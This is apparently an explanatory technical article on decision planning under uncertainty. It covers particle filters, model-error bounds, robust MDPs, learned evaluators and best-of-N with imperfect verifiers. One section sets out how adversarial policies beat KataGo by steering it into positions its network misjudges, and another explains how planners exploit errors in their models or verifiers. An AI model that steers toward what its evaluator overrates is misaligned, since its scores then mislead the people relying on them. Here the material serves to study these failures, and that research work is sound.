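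C can be very large because of d_∞, a limit on how much more probable a sequence of observations may be under one particular course of events than on average. If a hazard has probability 0.01 and a sensor reacts only when the hazard is present, a reaction is 100 times as probable given the hazard as it is overall, so d_∞ is at least 100. Informative sensors make the bound worse because a single reading can shift nearly all the weight onto a few particles. The ratios can multiply over several readings.

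Even without such a sensor, the formula gives an impractically large number of particles. For 5 actions, 10 steps, γ = 0.9, values of at most 10, an allowed difference of 0.2 and δ = 0.05, it gives about 14 billion. With d_∞ = 100, it gives 160 billion. These numbers are sufficient, but far fewer particles may be enough. In simulations on five benchmark problems, Lim and colleagues found that UCT on particle beliefs performed about as well as other leading planners for continuous observations.

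### A hazard that no particle represents

Suppose a belief gives a hazard probability 0.01 and the planner draws 100 independent particles from it. The probability that none of them represents the hazard is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

If the hazard is a driver who will not yield and none of the 100 particles represents one, the planner estimates the value of going as 1, when the true value is −9.01. Running the search for longer does not help, because every iteration starts from one of those particles. Another observation may not help either. If the other car fails to slow, the correct probability of the hazard rises to about 9 percent, but every particle's weight falls by the same factor, so the estimated probability stays at zero. It can rise only if the planning model allows a yielding driver to change their mind.

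Tan and Xu (2026) do the same calculation in *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* for a search task in which an object is in one of K places. The probability that none of J particles is at the true place is (1 − 1/K)^J, which is again 0.37 when J and K are both 100.

A small sample can also exaggerate a hazard. If one of 100 equally weighted particles has a driver who won't yield, the estimated chance is 1 in 100, ten times the break-even point. If the true chance is 1 in 2,000, the car should go, but about 5 percent of samples will contain such a particle and make it wait.

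The simplest remedy is to use more particles. With 1,375, the chance of missing the hazard falls to one in a million, but each simulated step of particle-belief planning takes about 14 times as long as with 100, so the planner can run fewer iterations in the same time. A hazard with probability 1 in 10,000 needs about 138,000 particles to reach the same one-in-a-million chance. These figures assume independent particles, but most filters regularly resample, copying high-weight particles and dropping low-weight ones. A thousand particles copied from a few originals cover far fewer possible situations than a thousand independent draws.

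Importance sampling takes less computation. The planner draws the hazard more often than its probability warrants and corrects for this with the weights. For example, it could draw half of its 100 particles from the hazard, giving each of these a weight of 0.02 and each of the others a weight of 1.98. The hazard then still counts for 1 percent of the belief, and the chance of missing it is negligible. Ordinary situations get only half the particles, so averages over the whole belief are about as accurate as with 51 equally weighted ones. Ordinary resampling would also undo the benefit, because drawing 100 new particles in proportion to weight would again leave out the hazard with probability 0.37. More importantly, designers can oversample only the hazards they have thought of. In 2019, Luo and co-authors extended the analysis of DESPOT to scenarios chosen by importance sampling.

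### Certifying a single action

An engineer may not need the exact value of each action if the planner can show that one action is better than the rest. In *Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees*, Kong and Indelman (2026) calculate lower and upper limits on each action's value by solving two easier problems. For the lower limit, the planner ignores some future observations, which cannot improve its result. For the upper limit, it learns the true state at some future steps, which cannot make its result worse. If one action's lower limit is above the upper limits of all the others, that action is optimal.

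At the junction, a car that delays and then ignores what it sees can at least keep waiting, which is worth 0. In 99 cases out of 100, a car that learns the other driver's intention gets 1, so it averages 0.99. Delaying is therefore worth between 0 and 0.99. Going at once is worth −9.01, so the planner can be certain that delaying is better without calculating its exact value, 0.39. When the intervals for two choices overlap, the method restores observations step by step until the intervals separate, so near ties can take as much work as the original problem.

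Kong and Indelman tested the method on a simulated robot that navigates to a goal using noisy signals from beacons. Over 100 trials of ten steps, the version with finite-time error bounds earned an average reward of 12.50, against 12.64 for the standard planner, and took 21 seconds instead of 346. A version based on POMCP matched POMCP's 2.5-second result in 0.05 seconds, but for that version they prove only convergence in the limit. In a simulated tunnel, similar bounds allowed the robot to skip replanning at 24 percent of steps, with rewards of 231.3 instead of 235.7. The planner estimates the bounds from samples, so it must widen the intervals by the sampling error before a gap between them can certify an action. The bounds also apply to the belief that the particles represent, so the method can certify the wrong action if the particles don't include the hazard.

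### Limiting the worst cases

The optimal action in these theorems is the one with the best average. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst fraction α of cases. For a cost X,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(X) = \min_{w}\left\{w + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X-w,\,0)\big]\right\}.$$

At the junction, going has a cost of 1,000 if there is a collision, which has probability p, and −1 otherwise. With α = 0.1, collisions make up a share p/0.1 of the worst tenth of outcomes, so the car should go only if p is below 1 in 10,010. This threshold is a tenth of the one for minimizing average cost.

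A designer can apply this measure to different quantities. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) applies it at each step to the uncertainty about the current state, then adds up the results as usual, so existing planners need only a new cost calculation. The bound on the error from using particles grows in proportion to 1/α, and the number of particles it requires grows roughly as (d_∞/α)². A smaller α makes the planner more cautious but requires more particles. If no particle represents a hazard, averaging the worst tenth of the sample will not reveal it.

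The tests covered four simulated tasks, with 200 particles and 500 runs per planner. In a pursuit game, two danger zones gave a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and a penalty of 90 with probability 0.1, so their average reward was zero. One standard planner spent 4.03 steps per run in the zones, and its risk-averse version spent 0.04. In a task where a robot pushes an object past an obstacle, the same change reduced collisions from 2.79 to 1.66 per run, but the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 64 to 33 percent. The theorem requires more than 200 particles at this risk level, and its search guarantees apply to simpler algorithms than the tree searches used in these tests.

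Limiting each step's risk does not directly limit the risk of the whole run. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, apply CVaR to the total cost instead. They bound this CVaR using a simplified model that needs less computation, then discard actions that the bounds show to be inferior. They report large speedups on several POMDP test problems.

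Estimating CVaR takes many samples when the worst outcome is rare. The paper quotes a bound by Thomas and Learned-Miller that holds for any cost with a known maximum. At the junction, with α = 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, using this bound to show that going is better than waiting takes about 150 million simulations without a collision. A calculation that uses the fact that there are only two outcomes takes about 30,000.

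### Adding up the errors

Tan and Xu's theorem covers a planner that learns its model from experience, tracks the state with particles and searches to a limited depth. The planner evaluates the leaves of its search with a shortcut called QMDP, which values each action as if the state would become known after one step. At the junction, QMDP would value delaying at 0.99 instead of 0.39. The 0.99 figure is a valid upper limit but much too high as an estimate, and it would be the same if the car did not look at all.

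The theorem splits the total regret into four parts, due to the learned model, the particles, sampling in the search and the shortcut. Tan and Xu measured each part separately on a variant of the Tiger problem, in which a player listens for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening a door.

| Source of error | What they increased | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| Particle belief | Particles, from 8 to 512 | 0.144 to 0.012 |
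| Sampling in the search | Simulations, from 4 to 512 | 0.171 to 0.015 |
| QMDP shortcut | Search depth, from 0 to 12 | 0.314 to 0.022 |

In this test the particle error shrank slightly faster than 1/√J. The theorem guarantees only a much slower rate, about J^(−1/37) for this problem's discount factor and sensor probabilities. At that rate, halving the error would take more than 100 billion times as many particles.

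The proof also assumes that every observation has some minimum probability in every state, and that the state keeps mixing, so that the effect of an early mistake fades. The object search violates the first assumption because an exact sensor rules out some states completely. The guarantee also does not cover how UCT chooses branches. Tan and Xu also ran a simplified version, with no tree search over beliefs, on simulations of walking robots and a health-coaching task. They present those runs as evidence that the method is practical and do not claim that the theorem covers the runs.

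## What is left of a guarantee when the planner's model is wrong?

No planning model of traffic or disease matches the world exactly, so an engineer needs to know how much a guarantee weakens as the model gets worse. The simulation lemma gives a worst-case bound on the error in a policy's value in terms of the errors in the model's rewards and probabilities.

### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh introduced the lemma in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it in this form for rewards between 0 and 1:

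$$\left|V^{\pi}(s)-\hat V^{\pi}(s)\right| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here V is the policy's value in the world and V̂ is its value in the model. ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward of any step, and ε_T is the largest error in the transition probabilities, measured as an L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences over all next states). For example, a model that gives one next state 0.005 too much probability and another 0.005 too little has an L1 error of 0.01.

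The derivation is short. A policy's value is the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Write R and P for the policy's expected rewards and transition probabilities in the world, with hats for the model. Subtracting one value from the other gives

$$V-\hat V=(R-\hat R)+\gamma(P-\hat P)V+\gamma\hat P(V-\hat V).$$

The first term is at most ε_R. The second arises because the model puts up to ε_T/2 of the probability on the wrong next states. The values of any two states differ by at most 1/(1 − γ), so this term is at most γε_T/(2(1 − γ)). The third is γ times an average of the errors at the next states, so it is at most γD, where D is the largest error in any state. Therefore D ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)) + γD, and solving for D gives the lemma.

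With a discount factor of 0.99, values lie between 0 and 100. If the rewards are exact and the transition error is 0.01, the bound is

$$\frac{0.99\times 0.01}{2\times 0.01^2}=49.5,$$

or about half the scale. An error of 0.01 in the rewards alone would give a bound of only 1. As *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, the transition error is multiplied by the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps here.

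The figure of 49.5 overstates the worst case. Its derivation lets the model misplace another 0.5% of the probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the true and modelled distributions overlap after t steps, which is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t. Their bound for the same numbers is 33.1.

They also describe an example that reaches their bound. A machine earns 1 per step until it fails permanently, and nothing after that. If the machine never fails but the model gives it a 0.005 chance of failing at each step, the true value is 100 and the modelled value is 66.9. In the reverse case, which is more dangerous, the model omits a real 0.005 chance of failure at each step, and the planner overestimates the value by 33.1.

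Most errors of this size do less harm than the worst case. Misplaced probability does no harm if the states involved have the same value, and the lemma uses the largest error in any state, including ones the policy never reaches. But an engineer who knows only ε_T cannot rule out the worst case.

Lobel and Parr show that the policy that is optimal in the model falls short of the true optimum by at most twice the value error. The error can double because the model may overestimate the value of that policy and underestimate the value of the best one. In this example the bound is 66.2 out of 100, so it guarantees very little.

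Error bounds are more useful when the horizon is short. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) considers a planner that simulates H steps and then scores the result between 0 and 1. If the model puts at most ε of the probability on the wrong outcomes at each step, the error in an action's estimated value is at most Hε, plus any error in the score, such as one from a neural network. With 20 steps, ε = 0.001 and exact scores, no estimate is off by more than 0.02, so an action that is better than all the others by more than 0.04 will have the highest estimate.

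### The wrong number at the junction

Suppose the planning model uses a 0.0005 chance that the other driver will not yield, when the true chance is 0.002. The model's value for going is 1 − 1001 × 0.0005, or about +0.5, but the true value is about −1.0. The probability is off by only 0.0015, but the rewards span 1,001, so the value is off by 1.5. Waiting is worth 0 in both cases, so the car goes when it should wait.

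More search makes the wrong choice more likely. With 1,000 iterations of "go", the planner makes the wrong choice with probability 0.61; otherwise it happens to sample a simulated collision and waits. With 10,000 iterations the probability rises to 0.97, and with 100,000 the wrong choice is practically certain. The convergence theorem holds with either model, but more iterations reduce the error when the model has the correct chance of 0.002.

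A figure such as 0.0005 might come from 2,000 recorded encounters, with a driver failing to yield in only one of them. If the true chance is 0.002, about 9 percent of sets of 2,000 encounters would contain one failure or none. More search by the planner provides no further evidence about the true chance, and a test simulator built from the same records would contain the same mistake.

### Why the chosen action tends to be overrated

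Model errors do more damage when a planner has many options. Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 0, and the planner's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.5, and the highest of a hundred would average about 2.5. A planner that picks the action with the highest estimate therefore tends to pick one that its model overrates. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

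The same thing can happen at the junction. Suppose the car has five ways to pull out, each with a true chance of 0.002 that another driver does not yield, and waiting is better than any of them. The engineers estimated each chance from a separate set of 1,000 recorded encounters, and going is better than waiting under the model only if a set contains no failures. As with 1,000 simulated attempts, each set has a probability of 0.135 of containing none. With one manoeuvre, the car would wrongly go 13.5 percent of the time. With five, the probability that at least one looks safe is 52 percent, and with twenty it is 94 percent.

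Fresh data from another 1,000 encounters using the chosen manoeuvre would reveal the mistake, because data that wasn't used to make the choice gives an unbiased estimate of the manoeuvre's value. Search can't provide this check because it draws all its samples from the model that made the manoeuvre look good.

Planners that look many steps ahead face the problem at every decision in the tree. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, describes a related effect called model exploitation. A planner moves towards the situations where its model is most wrong, because the model predicts the highest reward in some of them. People who check the model on ordinary data may never see these situations. The survey's second version of the simulation lemma reflects this with an added term for the difference between the policy being evaluated and the policy that collected the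 data.

### A model that passes its test and loses

Aguilar Martín's experiments measure this kind of failure in games. A language model receives the written rules of a game and some sample games, then writes a program that simulates the game. The program must reproduce every move in a set of randomly played games before a UCT planner searches in it.

The main game is a chess variant on a 5 × 5 board, in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's general. Aguilar Martín added a rule that if both generals are still alive after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decided 76 of 3,000 random games, or 2.5 percent. Competent programs reach the move limit far more often than random players, in 43 percent of games in one measurement and 27.5 percent in another.

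A program that leaves out this rule passes the test with 100 percent accuracy whenever the rule decides none of the sampled games. It is also right about at least 98 percent of the states that its own planner visits. To isolate the effect of the missing rule, Aguilar Martín used a handwritten program that was correct in every other respect. With draws counted as half a win, its planner scored 0.404 against an opponent that searched with the true rules. When both sides had the true rules, the score was 0.495. Each score comes from 2,400 games, and the 95 percent intervals do not overlap.

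Programs that a language model wrote from the incomplete rules did worse. Nine of 20 passed the test, and those nine scored 0.345 on average, probably because they had other small faults. When the model had the complete rules, all 20 programs passed and scored 0.471 on average.

The expected harm from a missing rule is the cost of playing without it times the chance that the test misses it:

$$\text{expected harm}=c\,(1-r)^N,$$

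where c is the loss in score, r is the share of random games that the rule decides, and N is the number of games in the test. With c = 0.091 and r = 0.0253, a test of 20 games misses the rule with probability 0.60, for an expected harm of about 0.055. A test of 200 games misses it with probability 0.006, and the expected harm falls to about 0.0005. These are averages over possible tests. A program that passed because its test missed the rule still loses the full 0.091. For a rule that decides only one random game in 1,000, the test would need about 5,100 games to be as reliable as the 200-game test is here.

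The chance of a miss also goes up if the developer keeps testing until the program passes. In one experiment, the language model got a fresh batch of 120 games after each correction. A single batch has a 4.6 percent chance of missing the rule, but the chance that at least one of seven batches misses it is 28 percent. Six of the smaller model's 20 programs passed without the rule.

Larger tests detected the omission, but the language models did not repair it. With 200 games per batch, the samples almost certainly included the rule, yet all 40 programs written by language models of two sizes left it out. Even when the error messages showed the expected and actual results side by side, none of 12 further programs included the rule.

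Aguilar Martín also proves a guarantee that holds when the model is wrong. If the planner plays the same game twice with the same random numbers, once with the true model and once with the faulty one, the two runs are identical until the search first uses a part of the model that is wrong. The loss in expected score therefore can't exceed the probability that this happens during a game. Unlike the simulation lemma, this bound doesn't count errors in parts of the model that the search never uses. It doesn't help at the junction, though, because the search uses the wrong probability every time it simulates "go".

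The bound suggests testing the model in the situations that the planner's search visits. In an artificial game called Beacon, each player has a hidden type, which the other can infer from a single move. Each player must make eight correct moves to reach a final round, in which both guess the other's type. About one random game in 65,000 reaches that round. A program that infers the wrong type only in the final round passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, then lost all 1,200 games against a correct program. When Aguilar Martín replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a competent planner using the true rules, the test found four errors and rejected the program.

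This is a small preprint by a single author, who designed the main example to produce the effect. He tried six other rules in two games, and none was both rare in random play and strongly decisive in competent play. He found no comparable problem in small games with complete rules. The loss ranged from 0 to 0.19 across batches of games. The experiments show that a model can pass an accuracy test and still mislead a planner, but they do not show how often this happens in practice.

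### Planning for the worst model in a set

If no single model can be trusted, a planner can prepare for a whole collection of them. This is the idea of a robust MDP, which Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui set out in 2005. The designer starts from a nominal model and chooses an ambiguity set, which contains every model within some distance ρ of it. The planner then values each action by its worst result over the set:

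$$Q(s,a)=\min_{R}\,\mathbb{E}[R]+\gamma\min_{P}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V(s')$$

The two minimums run over the reward distributions and transition probabilities that the set allows at state s under action a. If the set contains the true probabilities and rewards for every state and action, a policy's true value is at least its worst-case value. The designer can no longer claim to have found the best action, but has a lower limit on performance that holds despite some model error.

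*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam et al., ICML 2025) applies this idea to MCTS. The search still samples next states from the nominal model, but the backup step replaces the average over next states with the worst average that the ambiguity set allows. For S possible next states, this takes on the order of S log S operations, compared with S for an ordinary average, so it adds little computation.

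Dam and co-authors prove that the error in the estimated value at the root shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the same rate as for ordinary MCTS. The estimate converges on the worst-case value for the set, which may be far from the true value. They acknowledge that their proof does not show how the constants depend on the number of states and actions or on the depth of the search, so the theorem cannot be used to work out how many iterations are needed.

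Dam and co-authors tested the method with a budget of ρ = 0.5 and 100 random seeds. One test was the Gambler's Problem, in which a player starts with 5 units and bets whole units until reaching 10 or going broke. The planners searched with a fixed chance of winning each bet (0.4, 0.6 or 0.8) and then played with a different one. The researchers report that the robust versions kept a steadier success rate when the two chances differed. Their explanation is that the ordinary planner stakes everything on a single bet, which fails badly when the true chance is lower than the one used in planning, while the robust versions make smaller bets.

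Simple arithmetic points the other way:

| Strategy | Success if each bet wins with probability 0.6 | Success if it wins with probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| One bet of 5 units | 60% | 40% |
| Repeated bets of 1 unit | 88% | 12% |

Small bets do better than a single large bet when the odds are favourable and much worse when they are not. A planner that prepares for bad odds should therefore prefer the large bet. The robust versions may well have had a real advantage in the experiment, but probably not because they were cautious about bet sizes.

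The other main test was FrozenLake, the game of sliding across a 4 × 4 grid of ice. Here the planner assumed one chance of slipping, and the actual chance could be different. Each planner had 4,000 iterations. The three robust versions measure the distance between models in different ways, and the table gives the share of runs that reached the goal:

| Slip chance in the model | Actual slip chance | Ordinary | Total variation | Chi-squared | Wasserstein |
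|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 65% | 68% | 95% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 41% | 42% | 65% | 68% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 10% | 12% | 35% | 32% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 71% | 71% | 62% | 72% |

The chi-squared and Wasserstein versions did much better than the ordinary planner when the ice was more slippery than the model assumed (second row). But they also did much better when the model was exactly right (first and third rows), so protection against model error can't fully explain their advantage.

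In the last two rows, where the ice has a slip chance of 0.3, the ordinary planner did better with the wrong model. It reached the goal in 71 percent of runs when its model had no slipping, and in only 10 percent when its model was correct. A converged search could not do so much worse with the correct model. Probably 4,000 iterations are too few for a search with so many random outcomes, while a model without slipping is easy to search. If so, the table largely measures how well the planners perform with too little search.

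### How large the set has to be

The lower limit on performance is guaranteed only if the ambiguity set contains the true model. In the junction example, the nominal chance is 0.0005, the true chance is 0.002, and the set contains every chance within ρ of the nominal one. With ρ = 0.0015, the worst case in the set is 0.002, so the car correctly waits. With ρ = 0.0004, the worst case is 0.0009, so the planner calculates that the value of going is at least +0.1, and the car goes. The true value is −1.0. This does not contradict the theorem, because the true chance is outside the set.

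A large set causes the opposite problem. With ρ = 0.001 or more, the car never goes, even if the nominal chance that the other driver does not yield is zero, because the worst-case chance always exceeds the break-even point of 1 in 1,001. The car would still wait if the true chance were 1 in 10,000, at which going is worth 0.9. With a budget of 0.5, as in the experiments, it would plan for a more than 50% chance that the other driver does not yield.

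Dam and co-authors found a similar trade-off in the Gambler's Problem when they planned for a 0.6 chance of winning each bet and varied the budget from 0.1 to 0.9. Small budgets gave more wins when the true chance was 0.6 or higher, and large budgets did better when it was lower. They describe their framework as overly conservative. One reason is that the worst case applies separately to every state and action. A plan for a car crossing twenty junctions is computed as if every junction had the least favourable chance in its set, although a model that is too optimistic about one junction may be too pessimistic about another.

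The measure of distance also affects what the set can contain. Total variation, used in the junction example, measures how much probability moves, and it allows the worst case to include outcomes that the nominal model leaves out. Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far apart the outcomes are. A chi-squared set can make a rare outcome more likely, but it cannot include an outcome that has zero probability in the nominal model. If that model has no drivers who fail to yield, a chi-squared set of any size has none either. A budget of 0.5 therefore means something different for each measure, so the columns of the FrozenLake table do not compare equal amounts of caution.

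Data can help set the size of the uncertainty set. With one failure to yield in 2,000 encounters, a standard 95 percent upper limit on the chance of failure is about 0.0024. If the set extends that far, the robust planner makes the car wait. If failures continue at the same rate, the upper limit drops below the break-even point after about 12,000 encounters, and the planner can then let the car go. This calculation covers only the error from having limited records, and it assumes that future encounters resemble the recorded ones. If all 12,000 took place on dry roads, the true chance on ice could still be outside the set.

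## What happens when the search relies on a learned evaluator?

Even with a correct model, a planner can rarely simulate every future to its end. A game of Go can last well over 200 moves, and a car journey contains thousands of small decisions. Most recent planners therefore use a neural network as the leaf evaluator, which scores the situation where each iteration stops. This saves a lot of computation, but the network's errors enter the averages the planner uses to choose an action.

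### Three sources of error

*Executable Agentic Memory for GUI Agent* (Qin, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that operates phone apps. Standard MCTS evaluates a leaf by playing random moves from it, but this planner uses a small network to estimate the chance that random button presses would complete the task. That chance can be far below the value of the best plan. Suppose each screen has ten buttons and only one sequence of three presses works. After the right first press, random pressing succeeds 1 time in 100, while the best plan always succeeds. With accurate estimates, the planner still chooses correctly because every wrong first press scores 0. A biased evaluator does no harm as long as it ranks the actions correctly, but here an error of slightly more than 0.01 could reverse the ranking.

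The total error in a planner's estimate of a state's value has three parts:

$$\hat V_n - V^{*} = \underbrace{(\hat V_n - V_H)}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{(V_H - V_M)}_{\text{leaf evaluation}} + \underbrace{(V_M - V^{*})}_{\text{model}}$$

V* is the true optimal value, and V_M is the optimal value in the planning model. V_H is the value found by searching the model completely to depth H and scoring the leaves with the network. V̂_n is the search's actual estimate after n iterations.

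At a fixed depth, more iterations reduce only the sampling error. A deeper search also reduces the leaf error if later rewards are discounted, as in Shah and colleagues' bound. In a game without discounting, a deeper search helps only if it reaches the end of the game or positions that the network evaluates more accurately.

Suppose the model at the junction has the correct probability, 0.002, that the other driver will not yield. The search stops when the car is halfway across, and the network scores that moment as +0.5 when its true value is about −1.0. Every iteration that tries "go" then returns +0.5, so the average is the same after a million iterations as after one. Simulating another two seconds, until the cars have either collided or passed, removes this error and leaves only sampling error. If the model's probability were wrong instead, simulating those two seconds would not correct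 it.

Further search can also make the decision worse, which is the optimizer's curse again, caused here by the evaluator. Suppose half of all plans are good, and a planner picks the plan its evaluator scores highest. The evaluator scores good plans above bad ones, except for 1 percent of the bad plans, which it scores above all the good ones. A planner that examines 10 plans picks a good one 95 percent of the time. With 100 plans this falls to 61 percent, and with 1,000 to less than 1 percent, because the more plans the planner examines, the more likely it is to find an overrated one.

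Some planners also use a neural network as the model. Wang, Wang and Pajarinen (2026), in *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning*, train networks to predict both the result of each action and the value of the situation it leads to. When such a planner fails, it is hard to tell which prediction was the cause.

### The attack on KataGo

Go is a cleaner test because programmers know its rules exactly, so the model of the game has no error. The search must still make an assumption about the opponent's replies, but it can safely assume the opponent will make the best reply because one side's gain is the other's loss.

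KataGo was the strongest open-source Go program when researchers attacked it. It learned by playing against itself, and its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. It measures search in visits, which correspond roughly to iterations.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo, and its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training began with a random network playing an early version of KataGo. As the attacker started to win, the researchers moved it to stronger versions and then to versions with more search.

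The first attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo without search. It did this by inducing KataGo to pass too early, which ends the game, and its training took only 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped it completely. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the protected program, using about 14 percent of KataGo's training computation. It found a different weakness, which also worked against KataGo without the rule:

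| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last two rates are uncertain by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

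In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, as an amateur would. But its network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. KataGo's developer has suggested that the network uses local patterns to estimate whether a group is safe, and that this fails for large groups.

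More search corrects some of KataGo's losing mistakes, but not all. Of ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing mistake with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in five with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000. But an attacker trained against more search set its traps further ahead, on average 8.4 moves before the capture instead of 6.4. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with 1 billion visits.

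The attacker itself loses to amateurs, but people can use its attack against strong Go programs. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the attacker's game records and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS online server. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since reproduced the attack against several leading programs.

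### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. But after further training against that network, the attacker won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new attackers against each program:

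| Program | New attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| Transformer network | – | 78% |

The attackers in the first three rows used 9 to 26 percent of the computation that went into the programs they beat. The transformer's attacker had more training than the transformer, so that result is weaker evidence that an attack can succeed with little computation. It does show that the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks.

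All the attackers in the table capture a ring of stones, with variations that people handle easily. Another attacker beat the December 2023 program in 91 percent of games at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones, but won far less often when the program searched more. The nine rounds also produced a program that was weaker in ordinary play, losing 66 percent of its games against the KataGo network it started from.

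The defences did make attacks harder. Two further attackers won 81 and 91 percent of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits, but only about 5 percent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Wu and co-authors, in which a network combining convolutions and a transformer handled ring positions better than a convolutional network but remained vulnerable.

The same pattern appears outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks on a network that identifies errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network cut successful attacks at its weakest point from 36,610 to 1,339, but a newly trained attacker found another weak point.

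### Why strength did not prevent this

A program's average win rate weights each kind of position by how often it occurs. If q is the chance that an opponent brings about a position that the network misjudges, and f is the chance that the program loses from there, the program loses a fraction q × f of its games this way. Suppose f is 0.97 and ordinary opponents reach such a position once in 100,000 games. The program then loses about one game in 100,000 to this weakness, which is too few to detect in a tournament. An attacker who can always reach the position raises the same program's loss rate to 97 percent.

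Training by self-play has the same gap. The network learns from positions that its own style of play produces, and this does little to make it accurate on others. In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training did not reach one. Tseng and colleagues found that their transformer program became both stronger and more vulnerable to the original ring attack as they trained it for longer.

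Ordinary opponents seem to produce such positions rarely. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. For someone who uses KataGo to analyse normal games, its average strength is probably the right measure. That measure is less reliable when opponents look for the weakness, and players could copy the method once it was public. A planner can also reach misjudged situations without an opponent if its own search favours whatever the evaluator overrates.

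### Language models with imperfect verifiers

The simplest way to search with a language model is best-of-N, in which the model generates N candidate answers and a verifier chooses one. The verifier might be a set of software tests or another language model acting as a judge. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that most studies of the method assume an accurate verifier, and that such verifiers are rare in practice. Software tests can miss unusual cases, and one standard checker for arithmetic problems marks correct answers wrong unless they come after a set phrase.

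Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a program that submits a random accepted answer, or nothing if the verifier accepts none. Let r be the chance that a candidate is right, u the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer, and w the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The chance of submitting a right answer is

$$S_N = \frac{ru}{A}\left(1-(1-A)^N\right), \qquad A = ru+(1-r)w.$$

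A is the chance that the verifier accepts any one candidate. As N grows, S_N rises towards a ceiling of ru/A, the share of accepted answers that are right. With u = 0.9 and w = 0.05, the formula gives these results for an easier and a harder question:

| Chance that a candidate is right | Candidates | Submits a right answer | Submits a wrong answer | Submits nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 9% | 4.5% | 86.5% |
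| 10% | 10 | 51% | 25.5% | 23.5% |
| 10% | 100 | 67% | 33% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 1 | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| 1% | 10 | 7% | 38% | 55% |
| 1% | 100 | 15% | 84% | 0.2% |

More search never lowers the chance of a right answer here, but on the harder question it mostly produces wrong answers where there would have been no answer. It therefore does net harm when a wrong answer is much worse than none. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports a matching result for mathematical problems. When human experts rechecked accepted answers, they found more errors among those that had taken many attempts to obtain. A long run of rejections is evidence that the question is hard for the model.

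Iyengar tested the formula on published answers, mostly from models released in 2024 or earlier. For 98 percent of the problems in one mathematics set, at least one of a small model's many attempts was right, but the most common answer was right for only about 43 percent.

Extra checking helps only if it rejects wrong answers more effectively. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using the majority verdict of nine judge calls instead of one raised success by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the same change moved success by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so adding more judges mostly repeated the mistake.

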